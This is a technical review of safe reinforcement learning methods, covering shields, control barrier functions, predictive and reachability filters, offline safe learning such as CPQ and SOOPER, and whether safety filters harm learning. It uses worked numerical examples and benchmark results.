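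The computation happens before training. On a desktop computer, it took less than a second for the tank and two seconds for a nine-by-nine grid where a robot had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps. These are small problems, though, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that the time to build a shield grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, and that checking slows exponentially as the rules get longer.

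A shield can stay small if it ignores everything that does not affect safety. In another experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The agent received the car's exact position and heading, while the shield received only which sides of the car had a wall within 60 pixels. The shielded car never crashed, but an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The difference in detail was even larger in the video game Seaquest, where the agent controls a submarine and receives only the screen image. The shield tracked the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board, which was enough to make the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out.

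### Control barrier functions

A filter based on a control barrier function avoids listing states, because the designer supplies the safe set as a formula. With the car's margin as that formula, the condition given earlier becomes

$$m(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\kappa)\,m(s_t),\qquad 0\le\kappa\le1$$

If the margin is at least zero now, it cannot become negative, so the induction argument applies. The table shows how much braking the condition requires for different values of $\kappa$.

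| $\kappa$ | Margin required after the step (m) | Smallest sufficient braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.56 |
| 0.1 | 3.24 | 4.48 |
| 0 | 3.60 | 5.00 |

With $\kappa=1$, the filter only checks that the next state is in the safe set, so it intervenes as late as possible. With smaller values it intervenes earlier. With $\kappa=0$ the margin is not allowed to shrink, so the car has to brake fully. In this example, full braking always passes the filter because it keeps the margin constant.

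*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combines such a filter with two standard learning algorithms. The program estimates the unknown part of the model from data, with error bars. At each step, the filter looks for the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition for every next state within the error bars. The paper assumes that an action's effect on the next state is proportional to the action's size, and it uses barrier functions that are linear in the state. This makes the search a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly enough for real-time control.

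Sometimes no correction is large enough to meet the condition, for example because a motor is too weak. The program may then miss the condition by an amount $\varepsilon$, but the optimisation penalises this so heavily that it happens only when the condition cannot be met. If $\varepsilon$ never exceeds some maximum, the system can leave the safe set only by a limited distance. With the margin as the barrier function, the margin can fall to $-\varepsilon/\kappa$ at worst. A shortfall of 0.1 with $\kappa=0.5$ allows a violation of up to 0.2.

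If the condition always has a solution with $\varepsilon=0$, Cheng and colleagues guarantee that the system stays in the safe set with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the model also has no unknown part, the system is certain to stay there. Otherwise, their proof requires the error bars to be right in every state the system visits. Error bars that are right 95 per cent of the time at each step would give a much weaker guarantee over a long run.

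In the first test, the agent had to balance a simulated pendulum within 1 radian of upright, using a model in which the pendulum's mass and length were 40 per cent too large. The agents with a filter never left this safe region, while the same algorithms without one left it by a wide margin during training. At first, the filter was mainly what kept the pendulum in the region, and it held the pendulum near the edge. By the end, the learned policy kept the pendulum well inside and the filter no longer intervened.

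In the second test, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel. A soft constraint lowered its reward when the gap to a neighbouring car was less than 3 metres, and the filter enforced a hard constraint of at least 2 metres. There were no violations with the filter, but almost all runs without it had collisions, even late in training. One of the two learning algorithms never found a good driving policy, but its filtered version was still safe, as expected from the induction argument.

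Cheng and colleagues assume that the designer already has a valid barrier function, and acknowledge that finding one takes a lot of computation. According to Krasowski and colleagues, that work can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and moving obstacles make it harder still.

A filter can also leave a robot safe but permanently stuck if the agent keeps steering towards a goal behind an obstacle and the filter keeps cancelling the movement. Kushwaha and Biron list such deadlocks among the open problems of barrier filters, together with states where no action passes the filter's test.

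### Filters that plan a way out

A predictive filter does not need a formula for the whole safe set. It searches for a plan that begins with the agent's action, or one close to it, and ends somewhere the system can remain safe indefinitely. The method comes from model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead and executes only the first. Krasowski and colleagues describe a version by Wabersich and Zeilinger that solves

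$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{L-1}}\text{dist}(a,a_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{l+1}=g(s_l,a_l),\;\; s_l\text{ acceptable},\;\; s_L\in M$$

where $a$ is the agent's proposal, $g$ is the model and $L$ is the length of the plan. $M$ is a small safe set for which the designer already has a controller. For the car, $M$ could be the set of all positions in front of the wall at zero speed.

If the filter finds no new plan at the next step, it falls back on the rest of the old plan, which leads to $M$. The filter therefore only has to find one plan at the start, instead of needing a verified action in every state.

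A short plan makes the filter more cautious than necessary. At 8 metres per second the car needs 1.6 seconds to stop, so a filter that plans two half-second steps ahead can't find a plan that stops the car, even when the wall is a kilometre away. It would accept speeds of only up to 5 metres per second. A longer plan removes this limit but makes the optimisation problem larger, and the filter must solve it before the next action is due. When a system moves fast and the filter must also allow for disturbances, designers can often use only linear models.

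The safety guarantee is absolute if the model is exact, or if disturbances have known limits and every plan allows for the worst of them. Wabersich and Zeilinger instead used a statistical model learned from data, which can't give an absolute guarantee. Moving obstacles are again a problem, because a place where the robot can safely wait now may become unsafe later.

### Computing every state the system could reach

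Reachability analysis accounts directly for disturbances. If a slope or wind can change the car's acceleration by up to 0.5 metres per second squared, the filter can rely on only 4.5 of the car's 5 units of braking. The stopping distance then rises to 7.1 metres, the margin falls from 3.6 to 2.9 metres, and the minimum braking needed in the next step rises from 0.44 to 1.63.

Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs analysis does this for all states in advance. It computes the set of states from which the controller can avoid failure even under the worst possible disturbance. In a method by Fisac and colleagues, reviewed by Krasowski and colleagues, the agent acts freely inside this set, and a controller from the same analysis takes over at its edge. This gives a hard guarantee, and the set can have almost any shape, but the computation usually runs on a grid that covers the whole state space. With 100 grid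 points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points, and a drone with six variables needs a trillion. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four variables.

Set-based analysis does a smaller computation while the system is running. It computes a simple geometric shape that contains every state that could follow the proposed action, then checks whether the shape fits inside the safe set. For most shapes, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables. The shape usually includes some states that the system could not reach, so the filter sometimes rejects safe actions. In a version by Shao and colleagues, when an action fails this check, the filter tests random actions near it and executes the closest one that passes. If none passes, a backup policy takes over.

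### Moving along the constraint surface

Some robotics researchers change what the agent's actions do instead of checking whether each action is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) develops one such method, ATACOM. The designer writes each safety limit as $k(s)\le0$, where $s$ is the robot's state, and adds a variable $\mu\ge0$ for the distance to the limit, so that $k(s)+\mu=0$. This equation describes a surface, or manifold, in the combined space of $s$ and $\mu$. ATACOM turns every action into a movement along this surface, so any action the agent chooses keeps the robot within its limits.

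In the simplest case, a robot controls its own velocity along a line and must not pass a certain point. If it is a distance $\mu$ from that point, ATACOM can turn an action of size 1 into a velocity of

$$\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\mu^2}}$$

The robot moves at 0.71 when it is one unit from the limit, at 0.10 when it is a tenth of a unit away, and ever more slowly as it gets closer, and it never reaches the limit. A barrier filter would leave the action unchanged until the action broke the filter's condition. Liu and colleagues give this difference as the reason ATACOM was safer in their tests with a simulated drone. ATACOM also needs neither a backup policy nor an optimisation at each step.

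The method still needs a model of the robot and smooth formulas for the limits. The guarantee also requires that the robot's motors be strong enough and that the robot never reach more limits at once than it has independent controls. With bounded disturbances, violations are bounded but not necessarily zero. If the robot controls its acceleration instead of its velocity, the designer has to limit both its position and how fast it approaches that limit, for the same reason as with the car.

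Liu and colleagues tested what happens when these conditions fail by sending a simulated robot through a field of ten obstacles that circled in fixed patterns. When the obstacles moved at up to half the robot's top speed, the robot reached its target without a collision in every run. When they moved at up to the robot's top speed, the success rate fell to 90 per cent because obstacles sometimes closed in from several sides and left the robot no safe action. Without a measurement of the obstacles' speed, the robot succeeded in 55 per cent of runs with the slower obstacles and 34 per cent with the faster ones.

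Where the conditions hold, the method can make training on real hardware possible. A robot arm that had learned air hockey in simulation scored with 12 per cent of its shots on a real table. After 3,000 practice shots on that table, it scored with 71 per cent, and its violations in the regular evaluations stayed close to zero.

### The objection that models are unavailable or too complex

Critics object that researchers turn to reinforcement learning because they lack a good model. If they had one, they could often design a controller without trial and error. Even with a model, computing a safe set may be impractical for a robot with dozens of joints. There is some support for this objection in the literature: Krasowski and colleagues screened 620 papers and found only 47 with hard guarantees, few of which dealt with high-dimensional nonlinear systems.

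Alshiekh and colleagues reply that some model is unavoidable. If the safety of an action depends on the state, an agent can only know which actions are safe from prior knowledge or from failures. But the model can be much simpler than the system. The tank's shield needed limits on two flow rates but no information about the heater, which the agent had to learn about. For complex machines, Krasowski and colleagues similarly suggest using a model with a few variables, treating everything it leaves out as a disturbance, and checking against recordings that the real machine stays within the limits. However, a cruder model needs a larger disturbance, which makes the filter more cautious.

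*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids computing the whole safe set by building on a method that defines the set through a backup policy. The designer verifies only a small safe set $B$ around a resting state, where a simple controller is enough to keep the system safe. The full safe set consists of all states from which the backup policy reaches $B$ within a time $T$ without failing on the way. The filter can test a state by simulating the backup policy from there.

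The backup policy needs no proof, because a poor one reduces the number of states that pass the test but never lets an unsafe state pass. For the car, full braking stops within 6.4 metres, so the state 10 metres from the wall passes. A backup that brakes half as hard would need 12.8 metres, so the same state would fail. A better backup therefore gives the agent more freedom. Earlier versions relied on simple hand-designed backups, which typically covered only a small part of the possible safe set. Yun and colleagues train the backup by reinforcement learning to reach $B$ as quickly and safely as possible, then train a second policy to do the task inside the resulting set.

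They tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to keep to its lane and on a simulated drone with ten state variables that had to fly vertical loops. The agents were safe in every test and outperformed every method they were compared with. Ten variables are far too many for a grid, but the proof assumes that the designer knows the system's dynamics exactly and that nothing random disturbs it. The result therefore addresses the objection about computation much better than the one about missing models.

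How well these methods scale depends mainly on how many variables matter for safety, rather than on how much the agent observes. The Seaquest agent processed whole images, while its shield used three quantities. Alshiekh and colleagues read those quantities directly from the simulator, but a real submarine would need reliable instruments to measure them. None of these filters can guarantee safety if designers cannot identify the variables that matter or limit how they change.

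## How can past data keep exploration safe?

Past data can supply part of the knowledge that a filter otherwise takes from a model. An agent can use the data to start from demonstrations of safe behaviour, learn a whole policy without exploring, learn a model with bounds on its errors, or obtain a backup policy. All four uses depend on assumptions about how the system behaves in situations the data does not cover. The guarantees are also weaker than those of an exact model, because they hold with high probability at best and several limit only the expected cost.

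### Starting from demonstrations

An early example is PI-SRL, the algorithm from *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, which García and Fernández first published in 2012. It needs a teacher, such as a simple controller that does the task safely but not very well. The agent stores examples, each with a state, an action and an estimate of the return that follows. A state is *known* if it lies within a distance $\theta$ of a stored one.

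The agent begins by imitating the teacher. It repeats the action from the nearest example when it is in a known state; otherwise, the teacher acts and the agent stores a new example. This works better than only recording the teacher. When García and Fernández stored everything a teacher did in 100 runs of a simulated helicopter task, the agent had 600,000 examples and still kept crashing. Small differences between its actions and the teacher's added up until the helicopter reached a state unlike any in the records.

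Once the agent can imitate the teacher, it adds random noise to the stored actions to look for better ones. If the noise takes it into an unknown state, the teacher takes over until the agent is back in a known state. The agent updates its examples only after runs that earned nearly as much as the best run so far. The designer controls the risk by choosing the size of the noise. Without noise the agent learns nothing new, but with a lot of noise it often ends up far from any known state.

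PI-SRL does not guarantee safety. It assumes that similar actions have similar effects in similar states, and that the teacher can usually bring the system back from an unknown state. Distance to the nearest example is also a poor measure of danger at the edge of the safe set. At 8 metres per second, the car needs 6.4 metres to stop. If the teacher once began to brake fully 6.4 metres from the wall, a state 6.3 metres from the wall at the same speed counts as known, but even the teacher would crash from there.

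### Why value estimates fail on missing actions

When an agent learns only from offline data, the risk is that its finished policy relies on wrong estimates. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action $a$ in state $s$ with an update of the form

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the *new* policy would take there. The records contain $r$ and $s'$. But if nobody ever took $a'$ in a state like $s'$, its value is only a guess by the neural network.

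Some of these guesses are too high, and a policy that maximises value will pick those. Suppose ten untried actions all have a true value of 5, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 8.1 on average. An agent that explores would try the action, receive less than the estimate and correct it. An offline agent can't test the action, so the error remains and the update passes it on to earlier states. Estimates of cost can be wrong in the same way, so an untried dangerous action may look safe.

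Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that limiting the estimated cost can conflict with keeping the new policy close to the recorded behaviour. If the recorded drivers braked too late in half of their runs, a policy that stays close to the records will often brake too late as well. Deleting the unsafe runs could also remove the fastest starts, and the best policy might combine the start of an unsafe run with the braking of a safe one.

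### Constraints penalized Q-learning

The method of Xu and colleagues, constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ), treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. It works in three steps.

1. *Raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions.* A separate network learns which actions the records contain in each kind of state. Whenever the current policy proposes an action unlike these, the algorithm pushes up its estimated cost $Q_c$, with a target of 1.5 times the limit $l$. It also keeps fitting $Q_c$ to the recorded costs, so the estimates for familiar actions should stay about the same.

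2. *Ignore rewards that depend on unsafe actions.* When the algorithm updates the reward value $Q_r$, it counts the value of the next action only if that action's estimated cost is within the limit:
$$Q_r(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s',a')\le l\}\;Q_r(s',a')\Big]$$
The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

3. *Improve the policy by the same rule.* The agent maximises $\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s,a)\le l\}\,Q_r(s,a)$, so an action over the limit has a value of zero.

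The table shows the effect on three actions when the limit is 10.

| Action | In the records? | Estimated cost before step 1 | Estimated cost after step 1 | Reward value | Value used in step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake early | Yes | 2 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Brake late | Yes | 14 | 14 | 45 | 0 |
| Swerve | No | 3 | 15 | 60 | 0 |

Without step 1, the agent would swerve, because the network gives that action a low cost and a high reward. A value of zero deters the agent only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. The car's reward is −1 per step, so zero would be the best possible value, and the designer would first have to add a constant to the reward.

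CPQ belongs to both families because it changes what the agent maximises and uses data to decide which actions the policy may rely on. The cut-off is sharp, but Xu and colleagues describe the constraint as soft because $l$ limits an expected cost. They also tried combining the raised costs with a Lagrange multiplier, but this worked badly because the increase spread to familiar actions that resembled unfamiliar ones.

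### Improving on the recorded policy

*Safe policy improvement* uses a different idea of safety. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describes an operator who has a working controller and will not replace it with one that might do much worse. The aim is to use the controller's records to compute a policy that reliably performs better than the controller.

Some of Simão's algorithms use baseline bootstrapping, which departs from the old policy only where there is enough data. The algorithm counts how often each action appears in each state. If an action appears too rarely, the new policy takes it with the same probability as the old one did. Among the actions that appear often enough, the one with the highest estimated value gets all the remaining probability. Suppose the records for one state contain action A 120 times, B 60 times and C 20 times, matching the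 old policy's probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If the threshold is 50 appearances, C keeps its 10 per cent. If B has a higher estimated value than A, the new policy takes B the other 90 per cent of the time.

The guarantee is about return, so it does not rule out accidents. If the old policy crashed occasionally, the new one may too, and it will even keep a dangerous action that appears only a few times in the records.

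The technique needs many records because it needs enough examples from each state. Simão reduces the number needed by orders of magnitude in problems where each state variable depends on only a few others, since the algorithm can then pool records from different states. Simão also extends the guarantee to cases where the old policy is unknown and must be estimated from the records, such as when people made the decisions in crop management.

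### How a small safe set grows

An agent that learns entirely offline gets no data beyond the existing records. With a learned model and a bound on its errors, the agent can collect new data a little at a time. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction $\mu(s,a)$ of the next state and an uncertainty $\sigma(s,a)$, which is small near recorded data and larger elsewhere. The paper assumes that, with high probability, the true next state is always within $\beta\sigma$ of the prediction, for a known number $\beta$.

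They define the safe set with a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, its energy is often a good choice. If the policy lowers $v$ at every step from every state where $v\le c$, the system never leaves that set and eventually reaches the target. Since the model is uncertain, the algorithm requires $v$ to fall even in the worst case:

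$$v\big(\mu(s,a)\big)+L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(s,a)<v(s)$$

Here $L_v$ is a limit on how steeply $v$ changes. The algorithm checks this condition on a grid of states and adds a small margin for the states in between.

Suppose $v$ is 4 in some state and the model predicts that it will fall to 3.5. If the error term is 0.8, $v$ could rise to 4.3, so the state fails the test. If new data reduce the error term to 0.3, the worst case is 3.8 and the state passes.

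The agent starts with a simple controller that is known to work close to the target. It tries actions whose effects are uncertain, as long as even the worst outcome lies inside the safe set. Each measurement also reduces uncertainty about similar states just outside the set. The algorithm then searches for the policy that passes the test with the largest $c$, and the agent explores the larger set. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the system will return to the target from every state in every set the algorithm calculates. In their experiment, the agent learned to balance a simulated pendulum without ever letting it fall.

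A measurement inside the set provides information about states outside it only because the method assumes that the system changes smoothly and no faster than a known rate. The method also assumes that nothing random disturbs the system. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) add the practical objections that the method needs someone to reset the system at every step and that it depends on a grid, which is only feasible with a few state variables.

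### Testing each policy on many possible models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids the grid. Ideally, a policy would meet its cost budget under every model that fits the data, but there are infinitely many such models. The method instead draws a limited number of models at random and adjusts each one to stay within the error bounds as data arrive. It accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost is slightly below the budget on every sampled model. If at least one of these models is close enough to the real system, the policy also meets the budget on that system.

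For example, if a random model has a 1 per cent chance of being close enough, 459 models give a 99 per cent chance that at least one is. The policy must also visit states where the predictions are uncertain, so that the agent keeps learning. Exploration ends when no safe policy can do this enough.

With high probability, every policy that the agent uses during training meets the budget, but the proof sets an extreme standard for "close enough". If the closest model is wrong by up to $\zeta$, the budget must shrink by

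$$\zeta\,\sqrt{n}\;\frac{T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the length of a run, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the size of the random noise. With four variables, 100 steps, a highest cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, this is $200{,}000\,\zeta$. To give up only one unit of the budget, one of the models has to be accurate to within five millionths. Hardly any random model will be. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the proof can require a very large number of models. They found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

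In simulated tests with a pendulum and a cart that swings up a pole, the method stayed within the budget in every episode and came close to the best possible return. When the researchers checked policies only against the average prediction, the agent exceeded the budget on both tasks. They also trained a small race car on recordings of real runs, then let it keep learning on the track. It improved on its initial policy and stayed within the budget, while the version that used only the average prediction had higher costs.

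### Learning a barrier during exploration

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start without earlier records and use only the data that the agent collects as it explores. From these data their algorithm learns a barrier function $B$, which limits the *probability* of failure. If $B$ is at most $\eta$ at the start, at least $\nu$ in every unsafe state, and rises by at most $c$ per step on average, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within $T$ steps is at most

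$$\frac{\eta+cT}{\nu}$$

With $\eta=0.1$, $\nu=1$, $c=0.001$ and $T=200$, the limit is 30 per cent. The algorithm estimates the average rise after an action by combining recorded outcomes, giving more weight to those of similar actions in similar states. If an action would take $B$ above $\nu$, a filter makes the smallest change that prevents this.

The finished policies had no violations on five of seven simulated tasks, and a four-legged robot earned 5,820, compared with 1,404 for the best of four methods with a Lagrange multiplier. But training produced many violations, from 24 on a balancing task to 105,113 with the four-legged robot. On two of the simplest tasks, violations continued until late in training. The method could certify probabilities of staying safe that ranged from 57 to 97 per cent. These results support García and Fernández's point that an agent without prior knowledge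 must visit dangerous states before it can recognise them.

### SOOPER: a backup policy and a running account of cost

SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, trains a cautious backup policy on earlier data or in a simulator. The agent explores with a second policy, and the backup takes over whenever the run might otherwise exceed its cost budget.

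To train the backup policy from records, the researchers first learn a model of the system. They then train the policy in that model and lower its score wherever the model is uncertain, so the policy stays in situations the records cover well. If they have a simulator instead, they train a policy that remains safe when the simulator's settings vary.

During exploration, SOOPER learns a set of neural networks that each predict the next state. The amount by which they disagree, $\sigma$, serves as the measure of uncertainty. The *pessimistic cost estimate* answers a specific question: if the agent takes action $a$ now and the backup acts from then on, how much more cost could the run incur? It adds a charge for uncertainty to the predicted cost of each step:

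$$\bar Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k)+w\,\lVert\sigma(s_k,a_k)\rVert\big)\Big]$$

where $w$ is a weight. At step $t$, the agent carries out its own action only if

$$\underbrace{\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{cost so far}}+\;\gamma^t\,\bar Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

The backup takes over when the cost so far, plus the discounted sum of the predicted further cost and a penalty for uncertainty, exceeds the budget $d$. Suppose $d$ is 25, the cost so far is 10 and the discount $\gamma^t$ is 0.9. If the predicted further cost is 12 and the penalty is 5, the total is $10+0.9\times17=25.3$, so the backup acts. If the penalty falls to 2 as the model improves, the total is 22.6 and the agent may go ahead.

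Before each of its own actions, the agent therefore checks that the backup could still finish the run within the budget. The safety filters of the previous section work similarly, but they check whether the system can stay in a safe set. SOOPER also reacts to bad luck during a run by having the backup act for the rest of the run once the budget is used up. By contrast, a Lagrange multiplier changes only between policy updates.

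The agent trains its own policy in simulated runs of the learned model. A run ends when the backup would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of what the backup would earn from there. If a route earns 5 before the backup takes over and the backup would earn another 15, the route is worth 20, so the agent prefers a route that earns 30 without triggering the backup. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, because better data there reduce the uncertainty penalty and give it more freedom later. Since the switching rule enforces the budget, the agent can use an ordinary learning algorithm without a multiplier.

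### What SOOPER guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. They also prove that, if the system is not too complex to learn, the average return lost per episode compared with the best safe policy shrinks towards zero as training continues.

The most important assumption is that the backup meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. The proof also assumes that the random noise is normally distributed, that the system, rewards and costs change smoothly at known maximum rates, and that the uncertainty estimates are reliable everywhere. The tested program estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between neural networks, which does not ensure that the estimates are reliable everywhere.

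The weight $w$ in the proof can also be very large. With four state variables, a discount factor of 0.99, noise of 0.1 and plausible values for the other constants, $w$ is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.01 on a single step would then add 59 to the estimated cost, more than twice the budget of 25, so the backup would act almost all the time. In an experiment with several weights, the agent stayed within the budget more reliably at higher weights but earned less reward.

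The guarantee covers only the expected cost. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states for future work, along with systems that cannot be reset between runs.

### How SOOPER performed

In the simulated tests, the researchers trained the backup on one version of a task and let the agent learn on another, for example with a different pole length or motor strength. They compared SOOPER with three methods that started from the same policy: Primal-Dual, the usual approach with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier; CRPO, another algorithm for constrained problems without a safety guarantee during training; and SAILR, which also relies on a backup. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the budget, on average over 128 runs, throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that met the budget.

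In a test with offline data, SOOPER's backup learned only from 2 million recorded steps of a simulated robot that has to reach goals and avoid hazards. SOOPER again stayed within the budget and did better than Primal-Dual and the other two methods.

SOOPER also controlled a real remote-controlled race car, choosing an action 60 times a second. The car had to reach a point behind three tyres without hitting them. In five repetitions with a backup from a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the backup's reward and stayed within the budget throughout training. In another experiment, it also improved safely on a backup trained on 25,000 recorded steps, or about ten minutes of driving. This is good evidence that the method can work on hardware, but the real-car experiments compared it with the backup, not with Primal-Dual. The recorded driving also came from the cautious policy trained in the simulator,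 so that experiment began with prior knowledge. The cost of a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch used little of the budget.

In further tests, the quality of the backup affected how quickly the agent learned. When the researchers made the goal smaller, a hand-written backup that only braked also kept the robot within the budget, but the agent learned more slowly than with a backup that could already reach a larger goal. Agents learning the task from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, even with a safe backup. SOOPER's agent needed the backup less as training went on.

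A backup can also be trained in a simulator instead of from records. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) do this in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*. They switch to the backup based on the worst predicted outcomes, such as the worst 10 per cent. One of their test systems is a drone, which crashes if it does nothing, so an emergency stop could not serve as a backup.

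### Do the records have to include failures?

Designers need records of failures only if they have no other way to know what is unsafe. A designer who can state the failure condition, such as zero distance to the wall, can use safe runs to learn how the car moves and then calculate which states lead to a crash. PI-SRL also needs only safe demonstrations, because the teacher takes over in unknown states. CPQ needs a cost for every recorded step, and it can benefit from unsafe runs if parts of them earned a high reward.

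Tabbara and Sibai (2025) compared filters trained with and without unsafe records in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*. Their method trains a neural network as a control barrier function, with positive values in states labelled safe and negative values in those labelled unsafe. A network trained only on these labels may also give high values to states unlike any in the records. Tabbara and Sibai therefore predict where random actions would lead from each safe recorded state, and train the network to give lower values there. The filter then keeps the system away from both unsafe and unfamiliar states.

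The alternative they tested, by Castañeda and colleagues, learns only from safe runs. It samples random actions from each recorded state. If a policy trained to imitate the records would rarely take one of these actions, the method labels the resulting state as unsafe. This goes wrong when recorded runs lie close together, because a state that looks unusual for one run may be one that another run passed through safely.

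In a navigation task, a simulated robot had to avoid an obstacle using an overhead image of its surroundings. Averaged over three controllers, it collided in 1.3 per cent of runs with the conservative filter, 14 per cent with the same filter without the extra training, and 35 per cent with the filter trained on safe runs. When the robot received its coordinates instead of an image, both filters trained on unsafe records prevented all collisions. With the filter trained on safe runs, the robot reached its goal in only 6 per cent of runs on average. These results are evidence for including failures in the records, although the filters also differ in how they label unfamiliar states.

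Such records were easy to obtain in the simulator. For the version with coordinates, Tabbara and Sibai generated 2,000 runs and gradually enlarged the obstacle, which produced both safe and unsafe examples. For a real robot, the unsafe examples would have to come from past accidents or deliberate crashes.

### Results on offline benchmarks

Tabbara and Sibai also used two speed-limit tasks from Safety Gymnasium with recorded data from DSRL, a benchmark for safe offline learning. Each cell below gives the normalised cost and normalised reward, and a cost below 1 counts as safe. COptiDICE, BEAR-L and BCQ-L are constrained versions of offline learning algorithms. FISOR uses the recorded data to estimate the states from which the agent can still avoid failure, and maximises reward only within those states.

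| Policy | Swimmer, no filter | Swimmer, conservative filter | Hopper, no filter | Hopper, conservative filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all runs | 2.26; 0.44 | 0.94; 0.39 | 0.19; 0.04 | 0.09; 0.04 |
| Imitation of safe runs | 0.12; 0.43 | 0.03; 0.45 | 0.03; 0.57 | 0.05; 0.56 |
| COptiDICE | 1.65; 0.30 | 0.19; 0.28 | 0.01; 0.18 | 0.03; 0.17 |
| BEAR-L | 0.61; 0.16 | 0.42; 0.09 | 0.37; 0.16 | 0.20; 0.30 |
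| BCQ-L | 2.82; 0.25 | 1.40; 0.29 | 3.09; 0.50 | 1.16; 0.37 |
| FISOR | 0.01; −0.08 | not tested | 0.03; 0.08 | not tested |

On both tasks, imitating the safe runs without a filter earned more reward than any other unfiltered policy that met the limit. The more elaborate algorithms were either less safe or earned less. But in the navigation task with images, imitating safe runs led to collisions in 22 per cent of runs without a filter and in none with the conservative filter.

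On Swimmer, the conservative filter reduced the five policies' average cost from 1.49 to 0.59, while their average reward fell only from 0.32 to 0.30. The filter did not bring BCQ-L within the limit on either task, and Tabbara and Sibai state that their method has no formal guarantee. Mistakes in these two tasks are also relatively easy to correct, because a robot that exceeds a speed limit can slow down again, whereas a car that brakes too late cannot undo the mistake.

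## Does blocking unsafe actions worsen what is learned?

Blocking unsafe actions does not, in principle, have to worsen what an agent learns. If a safety filter intervenes only when necessary, the best policy the agent can learn with the filter earns as much reward as the best policy that is always safe. In practice, most filters also block some safe actions, and their corrections can hide from the agent how its own choices affect the outcome. A penalty on each correction often restores that information, so a filter and a penalty together can work better than either alone. But a penalty with the wrong weight can make the agent much worse at its task.

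### Why filters might hinder learning

The common view is that an agent with a filter learns more slowly and ends up with a worse policy. One reason is that the filter may be too conservative. Krasowski and colleagues warn that the agent may then learn only trivial safe behaviour, such as standing at the side of the road forever.

The agent and the filter can also work against each other. An agent trained without a filter may keep proposing an action that the filter keeps correcting, which makes the system jerk back and forth near the limit, a problem engineers call *chattering*. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured the overall effect of adding a filter to a policy trained without one, using a simulated drone. The policy earned 222 out of a possible 250 without the filter and 200 with it. Some of that loss comes from staying within the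 limits, which the unfiltered flights broke.

A third concern is that the agent can lose information it needs to learn. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that when a filter switches to a backup policy, the executed action no longer depends on the agent's proposal. The agent then learns little about how to change its proposals to avoid further interventions.

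### With a perfect filter, the best return is the same

Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that filtering need not lower the return an agent eventually reaches. Their theorem assumes a *perfect filter*, which never executes an unsafe action and never changes a safe one. An action counts as safe if every state that could follow it lies in the largest possible safe set. The filter may replace an unsafe action with any safe action, so the theorem covers both backup policies and projection to the closest safe action.

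The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which no proposal can cause a failure. Let $F(s,a)$ be the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$, and let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of safe actions. For any estimate $V$ of the value of later states,

$$\max_{a}\Big\{r\big(s,F(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}=\max_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}$$

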